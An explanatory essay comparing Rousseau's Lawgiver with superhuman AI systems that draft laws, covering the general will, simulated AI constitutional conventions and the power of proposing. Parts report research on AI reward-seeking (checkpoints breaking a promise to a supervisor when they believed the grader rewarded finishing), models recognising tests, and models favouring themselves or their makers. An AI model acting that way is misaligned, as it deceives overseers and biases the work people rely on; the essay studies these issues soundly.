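# Rousseau's Lawgiver and superhuman AI that drafts laws

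## Who should write the laws of a free people? Rousseau's problem

In *The Social Contract* (1762), Jean-Jacques Rousseau argues that a people is free only if it makes its own laws. But making good laws takes more knowledge and foresight than a people usually has. To address this problem, he introduced the Lawgiver, an exceptional person who drafts a people's fundamental laws but has no power to enact them. AI systems that write bills and constitutions have given the problem a new form, because the outside expert who drafts the laws may now be a machine.

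Rousseau's French word is *législateur*. G. D. H. Cole's widely used English translation uses "legislator", which today suggests a member of parliament who votes on bills. Rousseau's figure never votes, so "Lawgiver" is less likely to mislead.

### The compact and the sovereign

Rousseau starts from the problem that people are free by nature but need common rules that someone can enforce. He therefore looks for a form of association in which the force of all protects every member, and each "may still obey himself alone".

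His answer is the social compact, an agreement in which every member hands over his person and powers to the community as a whole. The terms sound alarming. Rousseau defends them by pointing out that everyone makes the same surrender, so nobody gains by making the conditions harsh, and that nobody surrenders to any particular person: each member acquires over the others exactly the right that he gives them over himself. (He adds in Book II that a member gives up only as much as the community needs, and then lets the community judge how much that is, which takes back a good part of the concession.)

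Rousseau's social compact turns a crowd into a collective body, which he calls the sovereign when it acts. The sovereign is all the citizens making law together. A king can never be sovereign in this sense, although that is what the word usually means in English. Each person is both a citizen who shares in making the law and a subject who has to obey it. Freedom depends on the same people filling both roles, since "obedience to a law which we prescribe to ourselves is liberty".

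Rousseau argues that the sovereign can delegate its power but not its will. A people may agree with what a wise man proposes today, but it cannot promise to agree with whatever he proposes tomorrow. If it simply promises to obey him, Rousseau thinks it stops being a people. He has therefore ruled out the easy solution of finding the wisest person and doing what he says before the problem of ignorance comes up.

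### The general will, law and government

The general will is what citizens will as members of the community, for their common good. Rousseau contrasts it with the "will of all", the mere sum of what people want for themselves. *Three General Wills in Rousseau* (2022), an article on how the idea changed across his texts, gives the example of a community deciding how to pay for a turnpike. Each citizen would like to use the road while the others pay, but each also favours sharing the cost equitably. Suppose each citizen proposes to be the only one who rides free. As long as nobody forms a coalition, every such proposal loses, and only the proposal to share the cost remains. This is one way to make sense of Rousseau's obscure remark that private wishes cancel one another like pluses and minuses. It also explains his distrust of factions, because a majority that bands together to ride free will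 win.

Rousseau insists that the general will is always right, and interpreters disagree about why. On formal readings, it is right because of the procedure, in which everyone votes on a matter that concerns everyone and the result applies to everyone. On "transcendent" readings, there is a fact about justice or the common good, and a vote can get it right or wrong. If there is such a fact, a sufficiently intelligent expert drafter could know the general will before the citizens vote, and the vote begins to look like a formality. No drafter could know it in advance if the general will exists only once the citizens have declared it.

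*Three General Wills in Rousseau* takes a position in between. The common good has a fixed content, since it must be good for each member, but in *The Social Contract* only the citizens' own judgement, expressed in a vote, makes a law legitimate. The best evidence for this is Rousseau's statement that nobody can be sure a private will matches the general will until the people has voted on it freely. But this statement is about what anyone can be sure of, so a reader on the transcendent side could accept it without conceding much.

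A law, in Rousseau's strict sense, is a rule that the whole people makes for the whole people. It deals with kinds of people and kinds of action, never with a named person or a single event. "Heavy vehicles pay double the toll" can be a law, even though it sorts drivers into classes, but "Perez shall collect the tolls" is only a decree, even if every citizen votes for it. The restriction matters because people voting on a rule for everyone each think of themselves, which gives them a selfish reason to want the rule to be fair. When they vote on Perez, most of them are judging something that does not affect them, so they lack that reason.

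Somebody still has to issue decrees. That is the job of government, the body that carries out the laws, whose offices Rousseau calls magistracies. Government is the sovereign's servant, even if a king heads it. Much of the current worry about AI in public life concerns government in this sense. *AI and the Social Contract* (Chung and Schiff, 2025) tests the governance of AI against five theories of political authority, from Hobbes to Nozick, and many of its cases come from welfare, policing and immigration screening, where a system applies rules to particular people. The Lawgiver's work comes earlier, when someone has to write the rules.

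### The argument of Book II, chapter 6

By the middle of Book II, Rousseau's account of the body politic seems complete. It has a people, a general will, a definition of law and a government that serves the people by carrying out the laws. He then introduces the Lawgiver, whom the philosopher Francesco Callegaro counts among the surprises Rousseau likes to give his readers. The argument for the Lawgiver takes up about a page at the end of the chapter entitled "Law".

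Rousseau argues that laws are the conditions on which people associate, so only those who are associating should settle them. Hence "the people, being subject to the laws, ought to be their author". He thinks his definition of law leaves no question about who should make the laws, but it doesn't explain how the people are to make them.

So Rousseau asks how the people will make their laws, and he plainly thinks his questions have no good answer. Will they arrive at laws by common agreement, or by sudden inspiration? Through what body will they declare their will? Who will give them the foresight to draft their decisions in advance, and how will they announce them when the need is urgent? A system of laws is a large and difficult undertaking, and Rousseau describes the people who must carry it out as a "blind multitude" that often does not know what it wants because it rarely knows what is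 good for it.

The chapter depends on a distinction between willing the good and seeing it. The people always wills its own good but does not always see it, just as a patient can want to get well and still pick the wrong medicine. Rousseau can therefore hold that the general will is always right and also that peoples make bad decisions, since the fault lies in "the judgment which guides it". He appears to have reached this formula gradually. In an earlier draft, the Geneva Manuscript, the only difficulty is knowing how to consult the general will properly, as if it were already there to look up. *Three General Wills in Rousseau* treats the change of wording as a measure of how far he had moved towards a general will that comes out of the citizens' own judgements.

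To improve those judgements, Rousseau says, the public must come to see things as they are, "and sometimes as they ought to appear to it". Someone must protect it from the pull of private interests, teach it to connect distant times and places, and make it weigh an attractive advantage now against a hidden harm later. Private individuals see the good but reject it, presumably because it requires some sacrifice, so they must be compelled to bring their wills into line with their reason. The public wills the good but fails to see it, so it needs teaching. If both efforts succeed, understanding and will come together in one body. Rousseau ends the chapter by concluding, "This makes a legislator necessary".

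Rousseau's conclusion doesn't follow from his premises, which show at most that a people needs guidance. That guidance might come from schools, a council, or the citizens' own experience of bad laws. Nothing in chapter 6 requires it to come from one person, let alone someone outside the state. Book IV gives part of an answer. Rousseau writes there that in a well-ordered state anyone with good sense can perceive the common good. So a people is blind to the common good mainly at its beginning, and it needs a Lawgiver at its founding but not for every later statute.

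That helps Rousseau, but it makes the argument harder to apply to a country that already has laws and voters who are used to them. There, the case for a superior drafter would have to rest on the difficulty of subjects such as tax codes or pandemic rules, not on the immaturity of the public. The phrase "as they ought to appear" is troubling in either setting, because a guide who shows people things in that way is managing their judgement rather than informing it.

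### What chapter 7 adds

The next chapter describes the Lawgiver, who would need to be a "superior intelligence" that knows human passions thoroughly and feels none of them. Rousseau grants that it would take gods to give laws to men. Besides writing the laws, the Lawgiver must be able to change the people who will live under them. He holds no office in the state and can neither command the citizens nor pass laws. Only the people's free vote can make his draft binding. He cannot force them to accept it, and a people that good laws have not yet formed cannot follow his reasons. He must therefore win them over in some other way, and founders have usually done so by crediting the gods with their own wisdom. Rousseau thinks such tricks do not last unless there is real wisdom behind them.

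### Advising, drafting and enacting

Superhuman AI here means an AI system that is better than the best human experts at designing laws and foreseeing their effects. *Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) uses a broader definition, AI agents that generally outperform people at cognitive and economically valuable tasks, but the narrower one is enough for Rousseau's problem. Even the narrower definition is demanding. AI agents can already generate legislation and even constitutions, as Kolt observes, but writing a competent statute is much easier than knowing how it will affect a country over thirty years.

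An AI system can advise on a law, draft it or enact it. It advises when it supplies forecasts, comparisons or criticism to the people who write the text. It drafts when it writes text that others can still amend or reject. It enacts when its output binds people without anyone else's vote. The United Arab Emirates announced a plan in April 2025 that combines advising and drafting. According to *AI-Generated Law* (2025), a new office would use AI to "regularly suggest updates" to the law and to help write it. In the Brazilian city of Porto Alegre, AI only drafted. A councillor used it to write a bill and did not disclose this until the council had voted, a case that *The Death of the Legal Author* (2026) draws on. The standard example of enacting is hypothetical. A law professor asked whether laws would be valid if "Congress.ai" promulgated them without consulting any human being, and *AI and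 The Ordinance of Reason*, by Gandall, Kieffaber and McLaren, replies to that professor.

In Rousseau's scheme an adviser improves the judgement that guides the general will. A drafter stands where the Lawgiver stands. Whoever enacts takes the place of the sovereign, and only the citizens can hold that place. (Some writing on AI uses "sovereign" for a type of machine, as the title of *Tools, Oracles, Genies and Sovereigns* (2015) does. Here the word keeps Rousseau's meaning.)

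In *Can AI agents make law*, Ricaud and Galushko (2026) had language models play the members of constitutional assemblies for an imaginary community of AI agents. A single model played every character in a session, from the Idealist to the Libertarian, and the characters debated and then voted clause by clause. Forty sessions produced 40 constitutions with 627 clauses in total. By Rousseau's test even the votes were only drafting, because they were not the votes of a people. Ricaud and Galushko reach a similar conclusion for different reasons. They call the method an assistive instrument for human law-making, "not an autonomous one", partly because protections for humans did not appear when the prompt left them out. They also found that the models extended familiar legal ideas to new situations without working through what those situations would change. That limit may not apply to every system,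 since the six model families included none from Anthropic and only the open-weight GPT-OSS from OpenAI.

### A recent comparison

Rousseau was writing about human founders. His examples are Lycurgus, who gave Sparta its laws; the ten commissioners who drew up laws for early Rome; and the founders of Judaism and Islam. The comparison with AI is recent and appears in little published work.

Most writing on Rousseau and AI focuses on the general will. Kim (2024), in *Political AI and the General Will of Rousseau*, quotes the "blind multitude" passage and foresees "AI legislators", but proposes that AI could "assume the role of the General Will" by gathering opinion impartially. That would make the AI the sovereign, which Rousseau's ban on delegating the will forbids. Kim gives the Lawgiver only a few lines and regards the requirement that he be godlike as a mere wish. Tallent (2025), in *Rousseau's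 "General Will" and AI*, is more worried and identifies four ways AI erodes the general will, including the privatisation of public debate and the risk of technological despotism. Chung and Schiff mainly take from Rousseau the principle that citizens should author their own laws, and argue that co-authorship becomes an illusion when officials embed decisions in technical systems that citizens cannot see into.

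The most direct comparison is a blog post from February 2026, *Inscrutable AI, Deep Math, & A Legitimacy Problem*. It replaces "superior intelligence" with "AI" in Rousseau's passage and finds that the result seems to describe a contemporary fantasy of government by AI model. The match is striking but incomplete, because Rousseau's superior intelligence does not govern.

A remark that Kolt quotes from Joseph Weizenbaum, the computer scientist who built the early chatbot ELIZA, leaves out the same half of Rousseau's idea. Weizenbaum wrote in 1976 that the programmer creates universes "for which he alone is the lawgiver", and he was impressed by the absolute authority this gave, but Rousseau's Lawgiver has no authority. In *Evaluating Bounded Superintelligent Authority in Multi-Level Governance*, Rost (2026) argues that theories of government have always presumed rulers and ruled of comparable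 intelligence, and finds no established literature on a limited governing role for a superintelligence. Rousseau is at least a partial exception, because he imagined the widest gap in intelligence he could and concluded that the superior party may write the laws but must have no command over the people who live under them.

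## The superior intelligence: what a drafter of laws must know and want

Rousseau opens his chapter on the Lawgiver, which Cole's translation calls *The Legislator*, with four conditions that his superior intelligence would have to meet. It would know the passions without feeling them. It would have no kinship with human nature and yet know it thoroughly. Its happiness would not depend on ours, though it would be willing to look after ours. And it would be patient enough to work in one century and enjoy the result in another. In his view, only gods could meet these conditions.

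Each of these conditions joins two things that one person seldom has. A drafter must understand greed and pride to write laws that people won't evade, but if he feels them strongly, he may write laws that serve his own greed and pride. People mostly learn what envy is by envying somebody, so those who understand the passions best have probably felt them.

Kinship raises a similar difficulty. A member of a society has relatives and a trade there, takes sides in its quarrels, and tends to mistake local custom for human nature. A complete stranger is free of all this but knows nothing about the society. Rousseau mentions that most Greek towns had foreigners write their laws, which looks like a human approximation of the ideal. The foreigner had no relatives in the city, but he still had passions, and he knew the place less well than its inhabitants did.

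The condition about happiness concerns the drafter's motive. A drafter whose welfare depends on the citizens can profit from the laws he writes, but if nothing they do affects him, it is hard to see why he would take the trouble. Rousseau wants something close to a god, a being that needs nothing but still has goodwill toward the citizens.

The demand for patience guards against laws that please quickly. Good institutions impose burdens now and bring benefits later, perhaps after the drafter has died. Rousseau therefore gives his drafter one wish, "a distant glory", which is hard to reconcile with his other requirements. Love of glory is surely a passion, and it makes the drafter depend on what people will think of him. The best defence of this wish is probably that posthumous glory is a fairly safe thing to want, since a founder is more likely to get it if his laws turn out well.

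No human being meets this standard, and Rousseau knew it, because he goes straight on to discuss Lycurgus. Hill (2015), in *Founding and Re-Founding*, traces the figure back to Plato and to the half-mythical founders in Plutarch's *Lives*, and shows that Rousseau himself drafted proposals for Corsica and Poland. The conditions work better as a way to compare lawgivers than as requirements for the role. At first sight, an AI system looks more promising than Lycurgus because it has no relatives or career and has been trained on more law than any person could read.

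### Knowing how people will behave

In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) tested whether a machine can learn enough about human motives to write a rule that people like. The experiment was small, and its neural networks were tiny by present standards and could do only this task.

Four people played a game over ten rounds. In each round one player received ten coins and the other three received an equal amount each, somewhere between two and ten. Everyone privately chose how much to put into a common fund, which grew by 60 per cent, and a rule then divided the fund among the players. Koster and colleagues took three such rules from political philosophy. One divides the fund equally, so people who contribute nothing do well and contributions decline. Another returns to each player what they put in, plus the growth on it. The third divides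 the fund according to the share of their coins each player contributed, so a player who gives two coins out of two receives more than one who gives two out of ten.

The AI system had to find a better rule. Koster and colleagues first trained networks on about 4,000 sets of records to imitate how earlier players had behaved. They added a model of voting, in which each imitation player tended to prefer whichever rule had paid it more relative to its starting coins. They then trained the AI with reinforcement learning, which adjusts a system towards whatever earns it a reward, in this case votes from the imitation players. Finally, real people played ten rounds under the AI's rule and ten under a rival, and voted on which to play again for money.

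| Rival to the AI's rule | Votes cast | Share for the AI's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Equal division | 776 | 66.2% |
| Payment by amount contributed | 740 | 60.8% |
| Payment by share of coins contributed | 1,744 | 54.5% |
| Rule from an AI trained on perfectly rational players | 736 | 57.2% |
| Human referees, trained for about an hour and paid per vote | 244 | 62.4% |

The winning rule mostly followed the third philosophy, but it returned almost nothing to players who gave less than about half their coins. Where starting wealth was most unequal, it took 47.4 per cent against payment by share of coins, so neither rule was reliably ahead.

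The comparison with the "rational" rule is the most interesting for Rousseau's purposes. The two AI designers were identical except that one had trained on imitations of real people and the other on simulated players who maximised their own returns. The second designer's rule neglected the rich player and paid the poor majority, so the rich player stopped contributing and everyone, including the majority, ended up with less. The better drafter had evidence of how people react when a rule treats them badly, and it got that evidence from records, without feeling anything. When all the players started with the same number of coins, the two rules did about equally well.

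But the imitation players voted for whatever paid them, and the AI learned to win their votes. This is much closer to what Rousseau calls the will of all than to the general will. Koster and colleagues also accept that the method could favour a majority at a minority's expense, and say their results do not support "AI government".

Some of the same team later changed the objective. In *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour in a common-pool resource*, Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) had an AI allocate money from a shared pool that could run out, and rewarded it for the total that players took home over forty rounds. This is a modest step towards the patience Rousseau asks for. The AI's policy produced a surplus about 150 per cent larger than the best hand-written rule did, with less inequality. It cut off players who gave nothing back, usually for one to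 five rounds, and then made them a generous offer to draw them back.

The policy was also hard to explain, so the researchers wrote a simpler rule that copied its main feature, which was to reward contributors while the pool was low and share almost equally once it was nearly full. Players judged the simple rule fairer and easier to understand, and said they would rather play under it again, although a retrained version of the AI earned them more. The researchers described the simple rule clearly and the AI's policy in deliberately vague terms, so the comparison is not quite fair, but it is still relevant to whether citizens can check a law drafted by AI.

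*Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025) reviews the extension of such methods to auctions and taxes. All of this work has the advantage of using games whose results can be measured in coins at the end. Forty rounds take about half an hour, but nobody has run a comparable test over the lifetime of a constitution.

### What the simulated conventions knew

General-purpose language models have a different kind of knowledge, learned from what people have written. The forty constitutional conventions that Ricaud and Galushko simulated in April 2026 give some idea of what this knowledge amounts to when models draft fundamental law.

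About six themes appeared in all or most of the forty draft constitutions, and almost the only votes against them in the simulated assemblies came from a character designed as an authoritarian. Every constitution banned "digital slavery", and roughly 88 per cent included due process. Much of this shared content closely follows human constitutions.

Beyond the core, each family of models had its own leaning. Z-AI's model gave half of its clauses to freedom of thought and expression, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS gave 12 per cent. DeepSeek and Gemini devoted about a fifth of their clauses to prohibitions and harms, against around 8 per cent for Mistral and Z-AI. Since the brief and the imaginary people were the same throughout, the differences must come from the drafters. Whoever picks the model therefore influences the constitution, probably without meaning to. The order in which the characters spoke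 apparently influenced it too. An expert on digital rights, who always spoke first because its file name came first in the alphabet, supplied 36 per cent of the clauses that Ricaud and Galushko could trace to a source, against about 15 per cent for each of the other debaters.

Ricaud and Galushko then measured novelty by comparing each clause with 187 national constitutions, three human-rights texts and five documents on digital rights and AI. Most of the new material was recombination, which applied a familiar legal idea, such as privacy or bodily integrity, to a technical object. Only one of the 627 clauses, a cap on how much computing power an agent may use to copy itself, was extremely far from both bodies of law. This is a minor criticism, because human lawmakers also borrow most of what they enact.

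The drafts were weakest where the subjects differed most from human beings. Of 49 clauses on an agent altering itself, 41 made it a right, and the drafts treated it as a kind of learning without addressing when learning becomes rewriting one's own goals. Of 86 clauses about ending an agent, only 18 specified who may do it. Rousseau's drafter is supposed to know its subjects "through and through", but these drafts showed much more knowledge of human law than of the beings they were written for.

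Rousseau also wants the intelligence to be "wholly unrelated to our nature". A language model fits this description poorly, because it learns nearly everything, including its prejudices, from human writing. Its knowledge of us comes from the same source as its resemblance to us, and it is difficult to see how a developer could remove the resemblance and keep the knowledge.

The conventions are also discouraging about care for others. When the brief described a world that humans could enter, only 9 of 20 constitutions contained any provision about humans. This is partly because the brief cast humans as visitors to an AI nation, and a brief about a human country would put people at the centre. Stronger models may also fill many of the gaps. The leanings seem less likely to disappear, because they presumably reflect differences in how each developer trained its models.

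### Having no passions and having no aims

Much of the appeal of a machine Lawgiver rests on its lack of feelings. Whether AI systems feel anything is an open question, but it may matter less for lawmaking than whether they have aims. An aim here is only a result towards which a system steers, as a chess program steers towards checkmate without wanting it. Rousseau worries about passions because they distort the laws, and an unfelt aim could distort them just as much. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) reports that language models favour themselves, contrary to the natural expectation that a system without sentience would not.

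Training is one source of such aims. Developers improve language models by having an automatic grader score their outputs and reinforcing whatever scores well. The trained model may do the task as intended, or it may do whatever it expects the grader to score well. As long as the grader gives high scores to the intended outputs, nobody can tell from the model's behavior which of these it is doing.

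*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by the safety organisation Apollo Research and OpenAI, describes a way to separate them. The researchers took intermediate versions of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run without safety training, and trained two copies of each on thousands of invented documents. One copy learned to believe that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Both copies then faced a coding task in which they had to either keep an explicit promise to a supervisor or break it to finish the work.

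A version from late in training broke the promise 87 per cent of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing, and 9 per cent when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version the figures were 40 and 24 per cent. On coding style, where no choice was right or wrong, beliefs about what the grader rewarded also tended to affect the model's choices more as training went on. The results cover a narrow set of coding tasks and unfinished models that had not yet had safety training, so they do not describe the systems that legislators use.

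They do show how a drafter could come to value approval more than the laws being approved. If an assembly's vote serves as the grader, a good draft and one that merely pleases will look alike on the day of the vote. The 2022 experiment trained its designer only to win votes. The distant glory Rousseau describes has the opposite effect, because it rewards the drafter only after the laws have had time to fail.

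The aims of finished systems are harder to establish. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the company would very probably have noticed severe misalignment, meaning aims its developers did not intend, if it ran through all of a model's behaviour. One limit the report lists is that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the argument for the evaluation group METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their review was light and based only on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed it, though it removed nothing.

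A superhuman Lawgiver's capabilities are by definition no longer limited in that way, so the main reason for confidence in present systems would not carry over to it. Even well-founded confidence that it would not cause a catastrophe would give us little reason to rule out a slight, steady bias in its drafting of a tax code.

### The interests of the maker

Unlike Lycurgus, an AI drafter is made by a company that earns revenue, faces lawsuits and answers to regulators, and some of the laws the AI might draft would govern that company.

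Finke and Casper (2026), in *Corporate Loyalty*, tested whether models favour the companies that made them. They had 21 models from seven companies discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies, and scored how favourable each answer was. Models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI were more favourable to their own makers than other models were, and more favourable to their makers than to rivals. On a scale where 0 means no partiality and 1 means total partiality, xAI's models scored 0.15, DeepSeek's 0.08, Anthropic's 0.05 and OpenAI's 0.04. Finke and Casper found no such evidence for Google, Meta or Alibaba. They cannot say whether the companies intended this, caused it by accident (perhaps by training on what their own staff write), or whether the models developed the tendency on their own.

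The effects are small, and in all four companies the newest models were the least partial. That could be progress, or newer models may be better at noticing when they are being tested. The tilt took a large statistical comparison to find, so a reader of any single answer would have little chance of detecting it, and a legislature reading one draft would have much the same difficulty.

Other studies have found mixed results. *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?* (2026) tested whether models choose their own provider's services when they write code. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro leaned slightly away from Google, by 4.5 percentage points, when it answered directly, but towards Google by 16.3 points when it worked as an agent, carrying out a task in several steps. Both OpenAI models tested shifted the same way, though by less. *Value Leakage* (2026) compared the probabilities that models gave to language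 models leading to human-level general AI. Gemini 3.1 Pro's figure was about 3.9 per cent lower when the post it was judging mentioned Google. So a model's partiality in one kind of work is a poor guide to its partiality in another. None of these studies had models draft laws, and researchers would have to measure partiality there directly, starting with bills on AI liability or competition.

### Human founders had interests too

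No human drafter would pass these tests either. People who write constitutions own land, lead parties and hope for office. Rousseau makes the same point when he warns that a lawmaker who also ruled would let his "private aims" spoil his work. An objection to AI drafting therefore fails if it requires the AI to be free of every aim, because nobody has ever met that standard.

An AI drafter has one advantage over a human lawgiver such as Lycurgus, which is that researchers can copy it, give the copies opposite beliefs about who will reward them, and compare the laws they write. Højmark and colleagues did roughly that with a language model, and Finke and Casper could put the same question to 21 models and count the answers. The advantage shrinks if the drafter knows that it is being tested. Højmark and colleagues quote a model that reasons it should side with users because that is what graders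 will reward. A superhuman system would presumably be better at tailoring its answers to graders than these researchers were at detecting it.

Human interests are easier to discount because they are familiar. Citizens know, for example, that a landowner has reasons to dislike a land tax. In a convention of many delegates, rival interests also partly offset each other. Finke and Casper point out that people's biases vary while a model's biases are the same in every copy, so ten legislatures using one system might all get the same biased advice and mistake their agreement for confirmation.

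Ricaud and Galushko suggest combining several models so that one covers another's blind spots, at a higher cost. That should work for leanings that differ between models, such as Z-AI's leaning toward free expression. It would do much less about an interest that all the developers share, and they may well share one in how AI is regulated. Rousseau did not expect to find a drafter without interests, and he says that Lycurgus gave up the throne before he gave Sparta its laws.

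## An office that drafts laws but cannot enact them

Since every drafter has interests, Rousseau relies less on the Lawgiver's character than on the terms of his office, which he describes as "neither magistracy, nor Sovereignty". The Lawgiver can't be sovereign, since only the citizens together are. He can't be a magistrate either, because he works before there are any government posts to hold. In Book III, Rousseau explains that a people sets up its government by passing a law that fixes its form and then appointing people to the posts.

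Rousseau's Lawgiver gets no post after drafting the laws. His office "sets up the Republic" but "nowhere enters into its constitution", so he has no salary, term or successor under it. Rousseau calls this "an authority that is no authority". He gives two arguments for the arrangement, one about who has the right to make law and the other about what power does to a person who writes laws.

### Why a draft needs a vote

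The argument about right has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Only the general will can bind the citizens, because that is what they agreed to in the social compact.
2. The drafter's will is a particular will, and nobody can be sure that it matches the general will until the people has voted on it freely.
3. So the drafter has no right to make law, and the people cannot give him that right "even if it wishes".

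The phrase "even if it wishes" goes beyond the premises. They show that each draft needs a vote, but a people might still vote once to let the drafter enact everything he writes from then on. Rousseau rules this out because he holds that the will cannot be delegated. Suppose a people has ratified two hundred AI drafts in a row and then votes to let all later drafts take effect automatically. In his view that vote is only a promise to obey, and the citizens have willed nothing about the contents of draft 201. He adds that even if a particular will always agreed with the general will, the agreement would be the effect "not of art, but of chance".

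That remark is less convincing for a system that can predict votes, since its agreement with the public would come from skill. And if counting votes only reveals the general will, as Rousseau suggests in Book IV, a good enough drafter might still make the vote a formality. The argument then has to rest on the first premise. Predicting that citizens would accept a law is different from their accepting it, just as a couple isn't married because all their friends are certain they will be.

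Rousseau holds that any law the people have not ratified in person is "null and void". He regards elected deputies as only the people's stewards, so a vote in parliament does not count as ratification. He concedes that very few nations have any laws by this standard. Applying his argument to a large modern state requires relaxing the standard to let an elected assembly ratify laws, and most AI drafting of laws now takes place under that arrangement.

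Rousseau allows one exception that a permanent AI drafter could exploit. He accepts that rulers' commands may pass for the general will if the people, "being free to oppose them", stays silent. A state might therefore let AI drafts take effect unless citizens object within, say, ninety days. But citizens who receive thousands of drafts a year can't read them all, so their silence would be poor evidence of consent. Rousseau described a related abuse, in which a government prevents people from objecting and then treats their silence as consent.

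### Why the drafter must not govern

Rousseau's other argument is about corruption. He holds that no one should command both men and the laws, because the laws of a lawgiver who also ruled would be "the ministers of his passions" and would often only prolong his injustices.

This argument applies only to a drafter with faults. A superior intelligence without passions could both govern and write laws without spoiling either, but it would still have no right to enact those laws, which would need a vote. This matters for AI because some people expect AI systems to be unusually faithful servants. *Tools, Oracles, Genies and Sovereigns* predicts that AI could do the work of government with "very low agency costs". Agency costs are the losses that arise when people who act for others serve themselves. If the prediction proved true, the case for keeping an AI drafter out of government would be weaker,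 but the case for ratification would not change.

Nobody can safely assume it yet. If one system both wrote the rules for disability benefits and decided the claims, and its developers rewarded it for closing cases quickly, it might come to favour rules that are quick to apply over fair ones. Citizens could vote freely on those rules and never notice the problem.

### Lycurgus, the foreigners and the ten

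Rousseau's first example of a drafter who gave up power is Lycurgus, who "began by resigning the throne". Abad (2024), in *El legislador extraordinario en El contrato social*, objects that this misrepresents the tradition. In the usual story, Lycurgus recognised a baby as the rightful king, became the child's guardian and reformed Sparta from that position. (Plutarch, the main source, doubted almost everything earlier writers said about Lycurgus.) Abad adds that the oracle at Delphi strengthened Lycurgus's power, and that it is hard to imagine anyone attempting land reform without considerable power.

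The objection doesn't weaken the argument about who has a right to make law, since history can't settle that question. It counts more against the idea that a drafter without power can get laws adopted. Abad thinks the founders Rousseau admires, including Moses, held the kind of power his theory denies them.

The Greek and Italian cities that brought in foreigners to write their laws are better examples, because a foreigner had no office or vote in the city. Rousseau adds his own city, Geneva, where the foreigner was the French theologian John Calvin. But Calvin settled there and dominated the city's life until he died, so he did have command over men. Like the foreigner, an AI drafter has no office or vote, but it may stay in use indefinitely after the laws are written.

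In 451 BC the Romans replaced their two chief magistrates, the consuls, with ten commissioners, the decemvirs, who were to write down the laws. According to Livy's *Ab urbe condita*, a history of Rome, the decemvirs invited public comment, amended the text on each point and submitted it to the Assembly of Centuries, which passed it. Mommsen adds in *The History of Rome* that the Romans engraved the laws on ten copper tables and put them up in the Forum. Rousseau quotes with approval the decemvirs' request that the Romans themselves be "the authors of the laws".

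Rome then appointed decemvirs for a second year, because people said that two more tables were needed. When that year ended, they stayed on. According to Mommsen, their pretext was that the laws were not ready, and Roman law partly supported them, because an end date could not legally bind magistrates appointed to revise the constitution. Rousseau says that they tried to keep power by forbidding the popular assemblies to meet. In the popular retelling *Legends of the decemvirate* (2016), they impose the last two tables by edict, which contradicts Rousseau's claim that they never tried to make law on their own authority. The details are uncertain. Mommsen reports the traditional ending, in which two of the ten killed themselves in prison and the others went into exile, but he thought that Roman aristocrats had turned the crisis into a romance.

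Abad considers the decemvirs a poor example because they were already an organ of the Roman republic, and their story shows how a government usurps sovereignty, not how a people first becomes free. This is a fair criticism of Rousseau's chapter, but their place in an existing government makes them more useful here, since any state that employs an AI drafter will already have a government. In their first year the decemvirs respected the citizens' right to vote. They also held the consuls' power over men, which did little harm until an unfinished draft gave them a reason to keep it. The drafting would never be finished in an office that suggests updates to the law indefinitely, as the United Arab Emirates plans.

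### Kings, dictators and oracles

Several better-known figures resemble the Lawgiver but have powers that he lacks.

| Figure | Designs the fundamental laws | Can make law without the people's vote | Commands people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rousseau's Lawgiver | Yes | No | No |
| Plato's philosopher-king | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rousseau's prince (the government) | No | No | Yes, under the laws |
| Schmitt's commissarial dictator | No | No, but may suspend laws | Yes, for a limited time |
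| Schmitt's sovereign dictator | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bostrom's AI oracle | Only if asked | No | No |
| Bostrom's AI sovereign | If its goals call for it | Yes | Yes |

Plato's philosopher-king has a claim to rule because he knows the most. Rousseau also admires knowledge but does not think it gives anyone a claim to rule. He compares the Lawgiver to an engineer who invents a machine, and the prince, who has less talent but more power, to "the mechanic who sets it up and makes it go".

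Carl Schmitt was a German jurist who sided with the Nazis after 1933 (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Carl Schmitt*). In *Dictatorship* (1921) he distinguished the commissarial dictator, who temporarily suspends the law to save the existing order, from the sovereign dictator, who destroys that order to make way for a constitution that doesn't exist yet. *The Social Contract* was an important source for him, and Sferrazza Papa's *Democrazia sive dittatura* (2021) traces his use of it through three early works.

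In a passage that Abad quotes, Schmitt treats the Lawgiver, who has law without power, as the opposite of the dictator, who has power without law. He then argues that combining the two produces the sovereign dictator. Abad thinks Rousseau's own text leads to this combination, because the Lawgiver has to change human nature, and it is hard to see how he could do so with no power at all. The table suggests a more practical danger, that a Lawgiver becomes a sovereign dictator as soon as he gains the power to enact laws, which a state can give him without any violence.

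The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes several kinds of possible superintelligent systems, including oracles, which answer questions, and sovereigns, which act in the world on their own in pursuit of long-range goals. *Tools, Oracles, Genies and Sovereigns* takes up these categories and concludes that people can hope to control an oracle, but that a sovereign would be much harder to control, if anyone could control it at all. A Lawgiver is closer to an oracle, since both can only produce words. But somebody else chooses the questions an oracle answers, whereas the Lawgiver decides which problems the laws will address and offers the people a complete system.

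### Proposing is also power

Rousseau's position is most open to attack here. Holm, in *Reading Rousseau with Žižek*, points out that in a good society no citizen is supposed to depend on another individual, yet all depend on "the lawmaker's wisdom and recommendations". Holm objects partly because the Lawgiver deceives people. But citizens would depend even on a completely honest Lawgiver, because whoever writes the only proposal excludes every other one.

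Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, worked out how much power comes from proposing measures that others must approve. They had in mind school boards and public agencies that put a budget to a referendum. In their model, the agenda setter makes one proposal, and if the voters reject it, a fallback set by law applies. The model assumes that everyone votes and that the setter knows what the voters want.

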